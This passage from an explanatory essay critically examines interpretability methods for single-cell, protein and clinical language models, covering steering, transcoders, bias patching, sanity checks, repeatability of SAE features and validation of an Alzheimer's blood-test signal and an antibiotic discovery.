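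In a steering experiment in the same paper, Kendiukhov took 14 features that are more active in mature immune cells and multiplied their strength by up to five in immature cells. All three features in the last layer shifted every cell's output towards that of a mature cell, while most of the features in earlier layers shifted it away. The average shifts were only about 0.001 to 0.003 on a scale based on cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. The last layer also feeds directly into the output, so strengthening a feature typical of mature cells there should favour the genes of mature cells, which makes the consistent direction less surprising.

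Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, used a different tool on Cell2Sentence, the language model that reads a cell as a list of gene names. Each layer of a transformer contains an MLP, a small network that processes every token separately. A transcoder is a variant of an SAE that learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP. The contribution of one transcoder feature to a later one is then

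strength of the first feature × (its output direction · the later feature's input direction)

The part in brackets is the same for every cell, which separates the model's fixed wiring from what happens in a particular cell.

The transcoders were far from an exact replacement for the MLPs. The model's prediction error (its loss) was 2.48 with its own MLPs, 4.63 with transcoders and 12.67 with no MLPs. By the recovery formula, the transcoders restored (4.63 − 12.67)/(2.48 − 12.67) = 0.79 of what the MLPs contribute. But the loss is logarithmic. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the rise of 2.15 with transcoders means the model typically gives the correct next token about a ninth of its former probability.

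The team traced a circuit for one cell that the model had correctly identified as endothelial, the type that lines blood vessels. Three genes known to be typical of such cells, including VWF, contributed strongly. Many other features in the circuit responded to the words of the prompt. Of 20 randomly chosen features from a middle layer, only 7 responded consistently to particular genes or gene families, while others responded to fragments of names, such as "OCK" in ROCK1 and ROCK2. The team did not ablate the circuit in the original model, so the result is a plausible hypothesis about one prediction.

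### Medical questions and patients' demographics

At Brown University, Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Biomedical Question Answering Pathways in Large Language Models*, an undergraduate honours thesis, looked for circuits in a small version of Llama 3.2 with a billion weights. The model had to answer yes or no to 100 research questions from PubMedQA. The clean input contained the abstract of a relevant paper, and the corrupted input left it out. Wang estimated the effect of each link e on the model's preference for the correct answer, L, with the formula

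effect ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e_clean

This requires only two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, instead of a separate run for every link. Like any gradient-based method, it can give a wrong estimate for a part whose effect has levelled off.

Wang then fine-tuned the model on PubMedQA and repeated the analysis. Only 17 of the 100 most important links were the same before and after, though nearly all the MLPs in the circuits and about half of the attention heads stayed the same. Wang thinks fine-tuning made the computation more efficient, but the model may also have come to rely less on the abstracts. Removing them lowered the original model's accuracy from 0.63 to 0.48, and the fine-tuned model's only from 0.67 to 0.64. The fine-tuned model also tended to answer yes when unsure. Its circuit may therefore explain how it processes an abstract without explaining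 most of its correct answers.

Other researchers use patching to find out how a patient's gender or race affects a clinical model. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) had OLMo-7B-Instruct write 1,000 short case descriptions for each of several diseases. In these descriptions, 94% of patients with multiple sclerosis and 98% of those with sarcoidosis were female, compared with about 76% and 64% of real patients in US studies.

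The researchers ran the model on the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the MLP activation for the last word. They copied it onto the name of the disease in the original prompt, and measured the effect with a version of the recovery score:

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability that the model writes "Male" as the patient's gender. A rise in p from 0.06 to 0.53 would score 0.5. The effect was concentrated in a middle layer. Copying the activation at its normal strength did not change the patients' gender, but when the researchers at least doubled its strength, every patient was male.

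To check whether the edit damaged the text, they used another language model to measure the text's predictability, which changed little. This test would detect garbled sentences but not a wrong drug dose. The edit also doesn't correct the bias, since a model that makes every patient with multiple sclerosis male is even further from the real proportions. An edit meant for diagnosis could also affect other text that the model writes. When the team took an activation from the words "prostate cancer" and strengthened it fivefold, it changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about people such as nurses and secretaries.

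Race was harder to change than gender. Both early and middle layers affected it, and patching a single layer had less effect, though patching several neighbouring layers together worked better. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, therefore advises against assuming that a model has a single "bias module". It describes suppressing particular parts while also steering the model more broadly.

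Ahsan and colleagues also tested whether gender affects a clinical judgement. They took 1,000 hospital notes about women with anxiety, removed the words that revealed their gender, and patched in either a male or a female activation. For each note they recorded whether the model considered the patient at risk of depression, and then computed

difference in risk = (1/N) Σᵢ (uᵢ − vᵢ)

where N is the number of notes, and uᵢ and vᵢ are 1 if the model predicts a risk for note i with the female and the male activation respectively, and 0 otherwise. If it predicted a risk for 300 patients as women and 250 as men, the difference would be 0.05. They report that patching gender did influence the predictions. In one example, the model found no direct sign of risk with the male activation, but with the female one it cited the patient's eviction and alcohol withdrawal.

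This difference shows that the model can use gender, but not that using it is a mistake, because doctors do diagnose depression more often in women. The team again doubled the activations, so the difference may also be larger than when the model runs normally.

It is not yet clear whether editing activations is a good way to make clinical models fairer. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) cites work by Karvonen and Marks in which such edits improved fairness more robustly than fine-tuning. Before using such an edit, a hospital would have to check that it does not worsen diagnoses that properly depend on sex or ancestry.

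### How interventions mislead

An ablation can miss an important part if the model has a backup for it. In the earlier example, where either of two parts is enough, removing one leaves the output at 3, so an investigator might conclude that the removed part does nothing. Removing both lowers the output to 0. A joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects is therefore the sign of a backup. If ablating one part, or a few attention heads, has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model does not use them.

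Kendiukhov measured joint effects in Geneformer by ablating eight sets of three features, most of them from the same biological pathway. The joint effect averaged about 0.59 of the sum of the separate effects, compared with 0.74 for pairs. He concludes that Geneformer is highly redundant. The features may carry overlapping information, but backups like the one above would make the joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects, which happened in only 7 of about 5,000 cases.

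His measure could also produce these ratios without any redundancy. If d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, as his description of the method suggests, the values of d do not add up even when the changes do. Suppose three features have equal and independent effects that add up. Removing all three triples the average change but multiplies the standard deviation by only √3. The ratio of the combined d to the sum of the individual values is then √3/3, or about 0.58. For two features it is about 0.71. Both are close to what he found.

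Interventions such as setting an activation to zero or multiplying a feature by five can also push a model into states it never reaches in normal use. The output then shows how the model reacts to an abnormal activation, which may have little to do with how it handles patients. The gender experiment raises the same doubt, because the male activation had no effect at its normal strength. Even patching can combine two normal values that never occur together. A useful control is to add a random direction of the same size. If the output changes just as much, the chosen direction has no special role.

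Finally, a circuit may hold for only some inputs. Nainani and colleagues studied two proteins with most of each sequence hidden, so ESM-2 may predict contacts differently when given a whole sequence. Kendiukhov found a strong link between two DNA damage features in leukaemia cells (d = −3.84), but the link was much weaker in a mixture of immune, kidney and lung cells (d = −1.30). Wang's comparison suggests that updating a model can also change a circuit, so a hospital that receives a new version of its software cannot assume that an old circuit still describes it.

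### Causes in the model and causes in the cell

An intervention can correctly identify a cause inside a model that is not a cause in the body. Suppose a regulator switches on two genes, B and C, which have no effect on each other. In undisturbed cells B and C rise and fall together, so a model trained on such cells can learn to predict C from B. Ablating the model's feature for B then lowers its prediction for C, so the feature is a cause of that prediction. But if a biologist turns down B in living cells, C stays the same because the regulator is still active.

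Kendiukhov tested his links against an experiment that had turned down genes one at a time in leukaemia cells. He took the main genes behind each pair of linked features and predicted whether turning down one gene would raise or lower the other. Across 282,250 gene pairs, the predicted direction was right 56.4% of the time. The predicted and actual sizes of the effects were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.038.

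Even 56.4% accuracy may overstate what the links reveal about gene regulation. If 80% of the predicted changes and 60% of the real changes were decreases, for example, pairing them at random would give agreement in 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of cases. Accuracy rose only to 57.3% when Kendiukhov restricted the test to links found in both models. He also tested, for each of 599 genes, whether turning it down affected its predicted targets more often than other genes. At p < 0.05, 36 genes passed this test, and about 30 would pass by chance. These results fit his earlier conclusion that the models mainly capture which genes are active together.

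## Testing an explanation against chance and simpler accounts

Kendiukhov tested Geneformer's internal links against real experiments, and chance alone could account for most of the genes that passed. A reviewer of any such finding can ask whether an untrained network gives the same result, whether the result holds when the analysis is repeated, how many comparisons the researchers made to find it, and whether something simpler explains it.

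### An untrained network

If an explanation method gives much the same result for a trained network and for an untrained copy with random weights, that result is not evidence of anything the model learned.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues made this test well known in 2018. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the heat maps before and after. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation, another popular method, hardly did, apparently because it mostly traces edges in the image. Such a map could outline a lung neatly without depending on anything the classifier had learned. Arun and colleagues later found the same fault in several methods on chest X-rays.

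In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the test to SAEs by training them on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion weights) and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE and used each description to predict which words in a text activate the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained network and the random copies overlapped. The scores fell almost to the level of guessing only when the team gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred.

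That last result suggests why random networks yield readable features. A random network normally receives the same vector for "the" each time and scrambles it in the same way, so an SAE can find a feature for "the" and a language model can describe it correctly. In the trained models, however, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random copies they still responded to only one or a few. In a single-cell model the tokens are genes, so a feature that responds to a single gene could easily come from an untrained network.

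A fair comparison requires researchers to analyze the untrained network as thoroughly as the trained one. Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each set of ESM-2's weights, then repeated the whole procedure, including the choice among six SAE settings for each layer. If they had tuned the SAEs only for the trained model, some of its advantage could have come from the tuning.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test for any method. The investigator chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy, how closely a circuit reproduces the model's output, or how well attributions match the effects of actually changing the inputs. She computes it for the trained network and for B untrained copies. Then

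p = (1 + number of untrained copies that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 copies do at least as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to bring p just below 0.05, but only if none of them does as well as the trained network.

The paper applies this test to probes for the sentiment of film reviews in the language model BERT. Probes on every trained layer easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 untrained copies of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the words themselves. A layer that fails the test may therefore still contain the information, but training added nothing measurable to what a probe could already find.

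Researchers also have to decide which weights to randomise. In a third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from a Pythia model's activations for their names. The trained word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation. When the researchers kept these vectors and randomised the later layers, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer, which was lower than with the trained layers. If they had also randomised the word vectors, the comparison would have credited the later layers with information already in the vectors. The same could happen with Geneformer, which starts from a trained vector for each gene.

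Circuits need this control too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites experiments in which exhaustive searches found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even in random networks.

Researchers can also randomise the SAE instead of the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on language models while holding some of the SAE's own weights at or near random values. These SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones on the readability of their features (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 compared with 0.72). In one of the three versions, each feature's direction could turn by up to 37 degrees during training, which leaves considerable room to learn in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions, so "random" is somewhat too strong for that version. Even so, good scores on these measures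 do not establish that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could count how many each SAE recovered. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variance. But three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them the most frequent, and the best type recovered 43%. So although Kendiukhov's SAEs reproduced 82% of the variance in Geneformer's activations, this is weak evidence that they found most of Geneformer's concepts. Features for rare cell types would be the easiest to miss.

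To show that particular features cause an effect, researchers need to compare them with randomly chosen features. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) describes a protein generator trained to activate 30 features typical of proteins from a particular part of the cell. Another model, ProtGPS, then predicted whether the new proteins would go there. For the nucleolus, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.99 with the selected features and only to 0.17 with random ones. But for P-bodies, granules that hold RNA, the score fell from 0.17 to 0.05 with the selected features and averaged 0.27 with random ones. The control was slightly too easy to beat, because training activated the random features less fully than most of the selected sets.

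### Repetition

SAE training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. Two runs on the same activations with different seeds can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features from two runs and counted a pair as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a match. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs that allow different numbers of active features.

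| Study | SAE | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | About 33,000 features, Pythia 160M | 42% of features shared by two runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | About 131,000 features, Llama 3 8B | 30% of features shared by two runs |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | About 16,000 features, GPT-2 | A feature reappears in about 75% of other runs on average |
| *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* | 64 active features | About 64% of features stable |
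| The same | 128 active features | About 56% stable |
| The same | 256 active features | Almost none stable |

The studies define agreement differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement within a single model fell when they made the SAE larger or allowed more active features, and rose with longer training. A researcher who enlarges an SAE to find more specific concepts should therefore expect fewer of them to reappear in the next run. The TopK design, which Adams and colleagues used on ESM-2, was also less repeatable than the older design with a sparsity penalty. Even across nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE did not appear in any of the others.

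A feature with a good description may not reappear when training is repeated. One of Paulo and Belrose's runs contained a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The most similar feature in the other run responded to characters inside longer words. A biologist who chose a protein feature for a laboratory experiment because its description was convincing could likewise find that another run lacks it.

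The stable features, which reappear in nearly every run, seem to matter most. Gerasimov and colleagues removed either stable features or four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much more. The unstable features often responded to fragments of words or punctuation.

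As a group, however, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise. Each run divided that region differently, but different divisions can both be correct. A claim about a whole group of features may therefore be repeatable even when a claim about one of them is not.

Investigators can train several SAEs and report only the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from such features and lost almost no reconstruction accuracy. If several runs take too much compute, investigators may be able to estimate stability from one. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, six statistics from a single run predicted which features would recur (AUROC 0.869) better than activation frequency did (0.610).

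These figures come mostly from language models, so biologists have to measure repeatability on their own models. When Kendiukhov trained a second SAE on Geneformer with more tissues, none of the three transcription factors that had passed his first test passed again. Even repeatable features can be artifacts, because all the runs use the same model and data. A feature that responds to a hospital's scanner, for example, may appear in every run.

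### The number of comparisons

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to depend on the photographs. The analysis tested many small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so a few passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after this experiment and includes a similar demonstration with an untrained BERT, in which several summaries of the activations correlate with the sentiment of film reviews at p < 0.05.

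Studies of SAE features can involve a very large number of comparisons. Comparing 4,000 features with 200 biological concepts, for example, takes 800,000 tests. If no feature is related to any concept, a 5% significance threshold still yields about 40,000 matches. If instead 2,000 of the pairs are truly related and the tests detect them all, the other 798,000 pairs add about 39,900 matches by chance, so about 95% of the reported matches are false.

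The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here it would require p to be below 0.05/800,000, or about 0.00000006. This makes even one false match unlikely, but it also rejects many real ones. Most large biological studies use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which tolerates some false matches but limits their share:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
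2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m.
3. Accept the first k results.

Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. Without correction, four pass at the 0.05 threshold. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.01, so only the first passes. The Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. Under the procedure's assumptions, at most 5% of the accepted results should be false on average.

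Researchers can also look for matches in one part of the data and confirm them in another, but they still need to correct for the number of matches they retest. If they retest 40,000 chance matches at the 5% level, about 2,000 will pass again. Correcting for 40,000 tests in the second set would remove nearly all of these. As with probes, the second set also has to be independent, without close relatives of the same proteins or more cells from the same patients.

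The number of matches can also mislead, because biological categories overlap. A feature that includes five cell-division genes by chance may match a dozen gene sets that share those genes, so the count overstates the evidence.

Correcting for multiple tests guards only against chance findings. It might not have ruled out the sentiment probes' results on untrained copies of BERT, which were well above chance. Those probes had found a real association, but training had not produced it. In a dataset with hundreds of thousands of cells, an association can also pass a strict threshold and still be far too small to matter. A reviewer therefore needs the effect size and the result for the untrained network as well as the corrected p-value.

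### Whether attention is an explanation

A repeatable, statistically sound finding can still have a simpler explanation than the one its discoverers prefer. The most thorough investigation of this problem in biology concerns attention weights, which many researchers have interpreted as showing which genes control which.

Language-model researchers had already debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights in several text classifiers often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of each word's importance, and that very different weights could lead to nearly the same prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected that these alternative weights had been fitted separately to each example, so a trained model might never produce them.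 They also argued that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or the only faithful one.

Cell biologists can change a gene and see which others respond, which gives them evidence that neither side had. In *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (BMC Genomics, July 2026), Kendiukhov used such experiments to examine scGPT and Geneformer in 37 analyses with 153 statistical tests. He asked separately whether strong attention between two genes matches a known regulatory link and whether it predicts which genes will change when an experimenter alters one of them. Earlier studies had often treated these as one question.

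Attention contained biological structure. In Geneformer's first layer, it matched known interactions between proteins with an AUROC of 0.64, and this match weakened in later layers. Its match with known links between transcription factors and their targets instead strengthened in later layers, with an AUROC of 0.75 in a late layer. Kendiukhov recovered up to 1.85 times as much of the known regulation by grouping cells in similar states and scoring each group separately, since mixing different kinds of cell can hide a link that exists in only one of them.

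For the second question, he used experiments that had turned down genes one at a time in leukaemia cells and retinal cells. He compared attention with the correlation between two genes' activity, and with three measures of only the gene that might respond: its average activity, how much that activity varies between cells, and how often the measurement fails to detect it. The table gives the AUROC for predicting which genes would change.

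| Predictor | Leukaemia cells | Retinal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attention between the two genes | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variation of the responding gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three gene-level measures | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Gain from adding attention to them | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

In the leukaemia cells, each gene-level measure scored between 0.81 and 0.88, although none depends on which gene the experimenter changed. They work because some genes vary so much, or are so active, that an experiment can easily detect a change in them. Arun's average marking did well on chest X-rays for a similar reason.

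In the retinal cells, the conclusion depended on the choice of comparison. Attention did clearly better than correlation, which on its own could have suggested that Geneformer had learned regulation, but it added almost nothing to the prediction once the gene-level measures were included. In another set of leukaemia experiments, which turned genes up instead of down, attention did worse than correlation, with an AUROC of 0.55 against 0.65.

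To avoid choosing a favourable layer after seeing the results, Kendiukhov picked one of Geneformer's 18 layers in advance because it had best matched known regulation in brain tissue. A later search found another layer that scored higher in the leukaemia cells, at 0.743, but lower in the experiments that turned genes up. In Kendiukhov's February preprint, 63 of the 95 p-values that he treated as confirmatory remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

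A negative result could mean that the test was too weak, and he acknowledged in the preprint that he had no decisive way to rule this out. The published version adds a simulation of 300 genes with known links. When the links were present, including information about pairs of genes raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52. When he shuffled the targets, including this information made little difference. Links were easier to detect in the simulation than in real cells, because he had rescaled the genes so that their variation did not help predict the links. The simulation does show that his analysis can detect strong links between pairs of genes.

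### Removing the supposed regulatory heads

Kendiukhov then ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well they matched known gene regulation. Switching off the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 did not significantly lower the score of 0.704, while switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. He concluded that the supposed regulatory heads were less important than random ones.

Part of this result may come from how he measured it. He had obtained the score of 0.704 from the attention weights in layer 13. If he scored the altered model from the same weights, switching off anything in a later layer could not have changed the score, because a layer affects only the ones after it. This would explain why removing every head in layer 14 did not change the score at all. The heads that match regulation are concentrated in late layers, whereas random heads come from all of them, so removing random heads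 would tend to lower the score more, whatever their function. Removing the top heads also changed Geneformer's own output 23 times as much as removing random heads did. Kendiukhov cites this to show that the intervention worked, but it also suggests that Geneformer uses those heads for something.

His test on scGPT is more informative. He switched off 20 of its 96 heads and measured how well the remaining attention matched known regulation. The AUROC started at about 0.8 and fell in every tissue:

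| Tissue | Fall after removing the 20 top heads | Average fall after removing 20 random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Immune | 0.039 | 0.063 |
| Kidney | 0.046 | 0.077 |
| Brain | 0.101 | 0.067 |

Removing the top heads did harm here, but not consistently more than removing random heads. The results of removing random heads varied widely and each tissue contributed only 100 cells, so the top heads could still have a modest special role.

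The preprint's title stated that attention captures co-expression (which genes are active together) and not a unique regulatory signal. The published title claims only that attention adds nothing to gene-level measures for predicting an experiment's effects. This narrower claim fits his results better. In one analysis, attention's match with known regulation kept 97% of its strength after he allowed for co-expression. In another, on leukaemia cells, it lost about 76% after he allowed for measures of the genes' expression. A biologist could therefore use attention to suggest regulatory links to test in an experiment, but should not use it to predict how strongly genes will respond.

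### A finding that passes all four checks

Suppose researchers find a feature in the blood model that responds to unusually long DNA fragments. Untrained copies of the model lack the feature, it appears in every SAE they train, the finding holds after correction in a second group of patients, and the feature improves on predictions from a simple count of fragment lengths. The researchers can then say with some confidence that training led the model to represent something beyond the raw lengths. This is level 3 on Kendiukhov's six-level scale.

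They still need an intervention to show that the model uses the feature. Even then, more than one account of the computation may fit. If either of two parts is enough to produce a model's output, a circuit containing either one alone reproduces the output perfectly. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, preferring the simpler circuit doesn't help, because the two circuits are equally simple. An investigator has to set each part separately to discover that the network contains both.

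The fourth check also rules out only the simpler explanations that someone thought to test. A feature that actually responds to courier delays could pass every check, including the one in a second group of patients, if that group's blood samples travelled the same way.

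## Checking a finding in new patients and in the laboratory

To find out whether an explanation is true of the biology, researchers need evidence from outside the model. They can get it in four steps:

1. State the finding as a claim about patients or cells that does not mention the network. "This feature drives the score" becomes "people with cancer have more short DNA fragments in their blood".
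2. Rebuild the finding as a simple model that uses raw measurements, such as fragment lengths taken straight from the sequencing data. If the simple model predicts well, the finding no longer depends on the network or on the SAE that suggested it.
3. Fix the simple model and test it on an independent cohort, a group of people recruited separately whose samples went through a different process. This exposes chance findings and many local artefacts.
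4. Run an experiment chosen beforehand, in which researchers change the supposed cause and state in advance which result would count against them.

The second step may take days and the fourth may take years, so it makes sense to drop weak findings early.

### An Alzheimer's signal in blood

Pleiades, the Alzheimer's detector that the blood model resembles, has been through the first three steps. The company Prima Mente built it with 7 billion weights and trained it on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA and methylation. It then adapted the model to Alzheimer's using blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a clinical diagnosis, and the two groups were well matched for age and sex.

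In January 2026 Goodfire and Prima Mente published an analysis of how the detector works. Probes on the last layer of Pleiades accurately recovered each fragment's methylation and length, but less about where in the genome it came from. The team then trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classification performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

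The team had expected methylation to dominate, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's. Pleiades evidently represents methylation but seems to rely more on length, although gradients only estimate this reliance. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* mentions the team also ablated the main signals to look for subtler ones, but gives no results.

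The researchers also plotted the embeddings of fragments of different lengths, which formed a U-shaped curve. They looked for lengths where the curve bends unusually, on the theory that the model represents those lengths with different precision. Two such lengths were 147 letters, the amount of DNA wound around a nucleosome's core, and 167, which includes the linking DNA. This evidence is hard to assess because Goodfire describes the curvature at 167 as a minimum in one place and a peak in another.

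For the second step, the team calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments shorter than the nucleosome core, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 7 × 354 = 2,478 candidate variables. At a 5% threshold, about 124 of these would separate patients from controls by chance even if none were related to Alzheimer's.

The team therefore drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept the variables that the selection procedure chose in at least 90 of them. They put the eleven remaining variables into a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the variables into a probability. This selection rule removes variables that depend on a few unusual people. It protects less against a chance difference that runs through the whole sample, because that difference recurs in most of the resamples.

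The third step used 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA, who differed from the first group mainly in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. For comparison, the team built models in the same way from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the DNA came from.

| Variables in the simple model | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
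| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

### How much 25 people can show

The interval for fragment length lies above 0.5, which is some evidence that the simple model does better than guessing. But one patient's score could change the estimate considerably. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of a patient and a control, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the model ranked about 122 of them correctly. Moving one patient from the highest score to the lowest would make 13 of those pairs incorrect and reduce the AUROC to 0.70.

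It is less clear that fragment length predicts better than methylation. Their intervals overlap from 0.56 to 0.79, although overlap alone does not rule out a real difference. The better test is an interval for the difference, which is 0.23. Its standard error is

SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two AUROCs and r is the correlation between their errors. The published intervals imply standard errors of roughly 0.10 and 0.13. If r is 0, the interval for the difference runs from about −0.09 to 0.55, so methylation could be the better predictor. Both models scored the same 25 people, so their errors may well be correlated. With r = 0.5 the interval would run from about 0 to 0.46. Goodfire could calculate the interval directly by resampling the 25 people and comparing the two models each time.

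By the same reasoning, the table cannot show whether methylation adds anything beyond fragment length, because the gain from 0.78 to 0.84 is about nine pairs out of 156.

The team also tested its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, and it scored 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62). The team takes this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's and does not reflect brain degeneration in general. That may be right, but the classifier would also score about 0.5 if the signal came from how the Alzheimer's studies collected their blood samples. A study that collected blood from people with each disease and from healthy people, and processed all the samples together, would distinguish these explanations.

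Goodfire acknowledges that it cannot tell from its analysis whether fragment length tracks the disease or only correlates with a confounder. As a precaution, the team replaced each person's measurements with their ranks across the regions. If a delay lengthened fragments by 20 letters everywhere, a region with a median of 160 would still rank below one with a median of 170. But a delay that affected some regions more than others could change the ranks.

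The selected regions lie near genes plausibly related to Alzheimer's, including known risk genes. This is weak support, because the team had restricted the analysis to regions that distinguish cell types relevant to the disease. Regions drawn at random from the 354 might lie near such genes about as often.

### Later work on Pleiades

Prima Mente is Goodfire's customer, and employees of both companies wrote the study. Goodfire uses the result to advertise its platform, so both companies benefit if people believe it. The companies did publish the wide intervals and the warning about confounders. Goodfire says the biomarkers are undergoing experimental validation and a publication will follow, and the research report mentions work on larger cohorts. As of October 2026, neither company appears to have published results from this work.

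GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that a study called SANDBOX is using Pleiades at 15 sites in the UK to help classify patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease. It also reports an 89% "success rate" for detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, rising to 97% when combined with protein biomarkers, but does not specify what the rate measures. These figures are for the full model. SANDBOX could show that Pleiades works, but it would not show that fragment length is the reason unless the researchers also calculated the 11 variables for each patient and compared them with the full model.

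To be useful to a doctor, fragment length would have to improve on the existing protein tests, which set a high standard. In August 2026 the FDA cleared PrecivityAD2, which measures amyloid and tau proteins in blood. The Alzheimer's Association (2026) counts it as the third blood-based test of its kind, and its clinical validation study had 1,142 participants (Patient Care Online, 2026). Testing the fragment-length model on 250 people would narrow its interval from a width of 0.39 to about 0.12, because the width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of people.

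### An antibiotic class that reached mice

Chemists can often test a finding in an experiment without first checking it in a new group of patients. In the best-known example, Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues at MIT used a model whose predictions they could explain to find a new class of antibiotics in 2023. *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (Wong and Collins, 2023) summarises how they did it.

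Researchers first tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory to see which stopped the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing and which killed three types of human cell. They used the results to train graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. The networks then predicted the activity and toxicity of 12,076,365 other compounds. The team kept those with high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity, a novel structure and suitable properties for a drug. This left 3,646, or about 3 in 10,000.

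To explain the predictions, the team used a form of attribution that searches each molecule for the part that produced the high score. The search repeatedly removes atoms and bonds and runs the network on what remains. If a small fragment still gets most of the original score, the team calls it a rationale.

When several compounds share a rationale, chemists can test the hypothesis that other molecules containing this structure should kill the bacterium. The team computed rationales for 380 of the filtered compounds and tested compounds from this group in the laboratory. Wong and Collins report that the approach substantially increased the rate of true discoveries, though their summary does not give the rates. For comparison, *Pre-trained molecular representations enable antimicrobial discovery* puts the typical success rate of screening chemical libraries at 1% to 3%.

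The team then focused on two compounds with the same rationale. Both worked against drug-resistant bacteria, including MRSA, a form of *S. aureus* that resists common antibiotics. One also reduced MRSA in two mouse models of infection. Further experiments indicated that the compounds disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane. The networks could not have predicted this mechanism, because they had learned only from chemical structures and whether cells died.

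These experiments provide much stronger evidence than a second cohort could. The team made its predictions before testing the compounds, and a model that relied on a shortcut would have selected compounds that failed. But the success of two compounds does not prove that their shared structure kills the bacteria, since they may have other features in common. To test the rationale itself, chemists would make close relatives of the compounds, some with the shared structure altered and others with the rest of the molecule altered.

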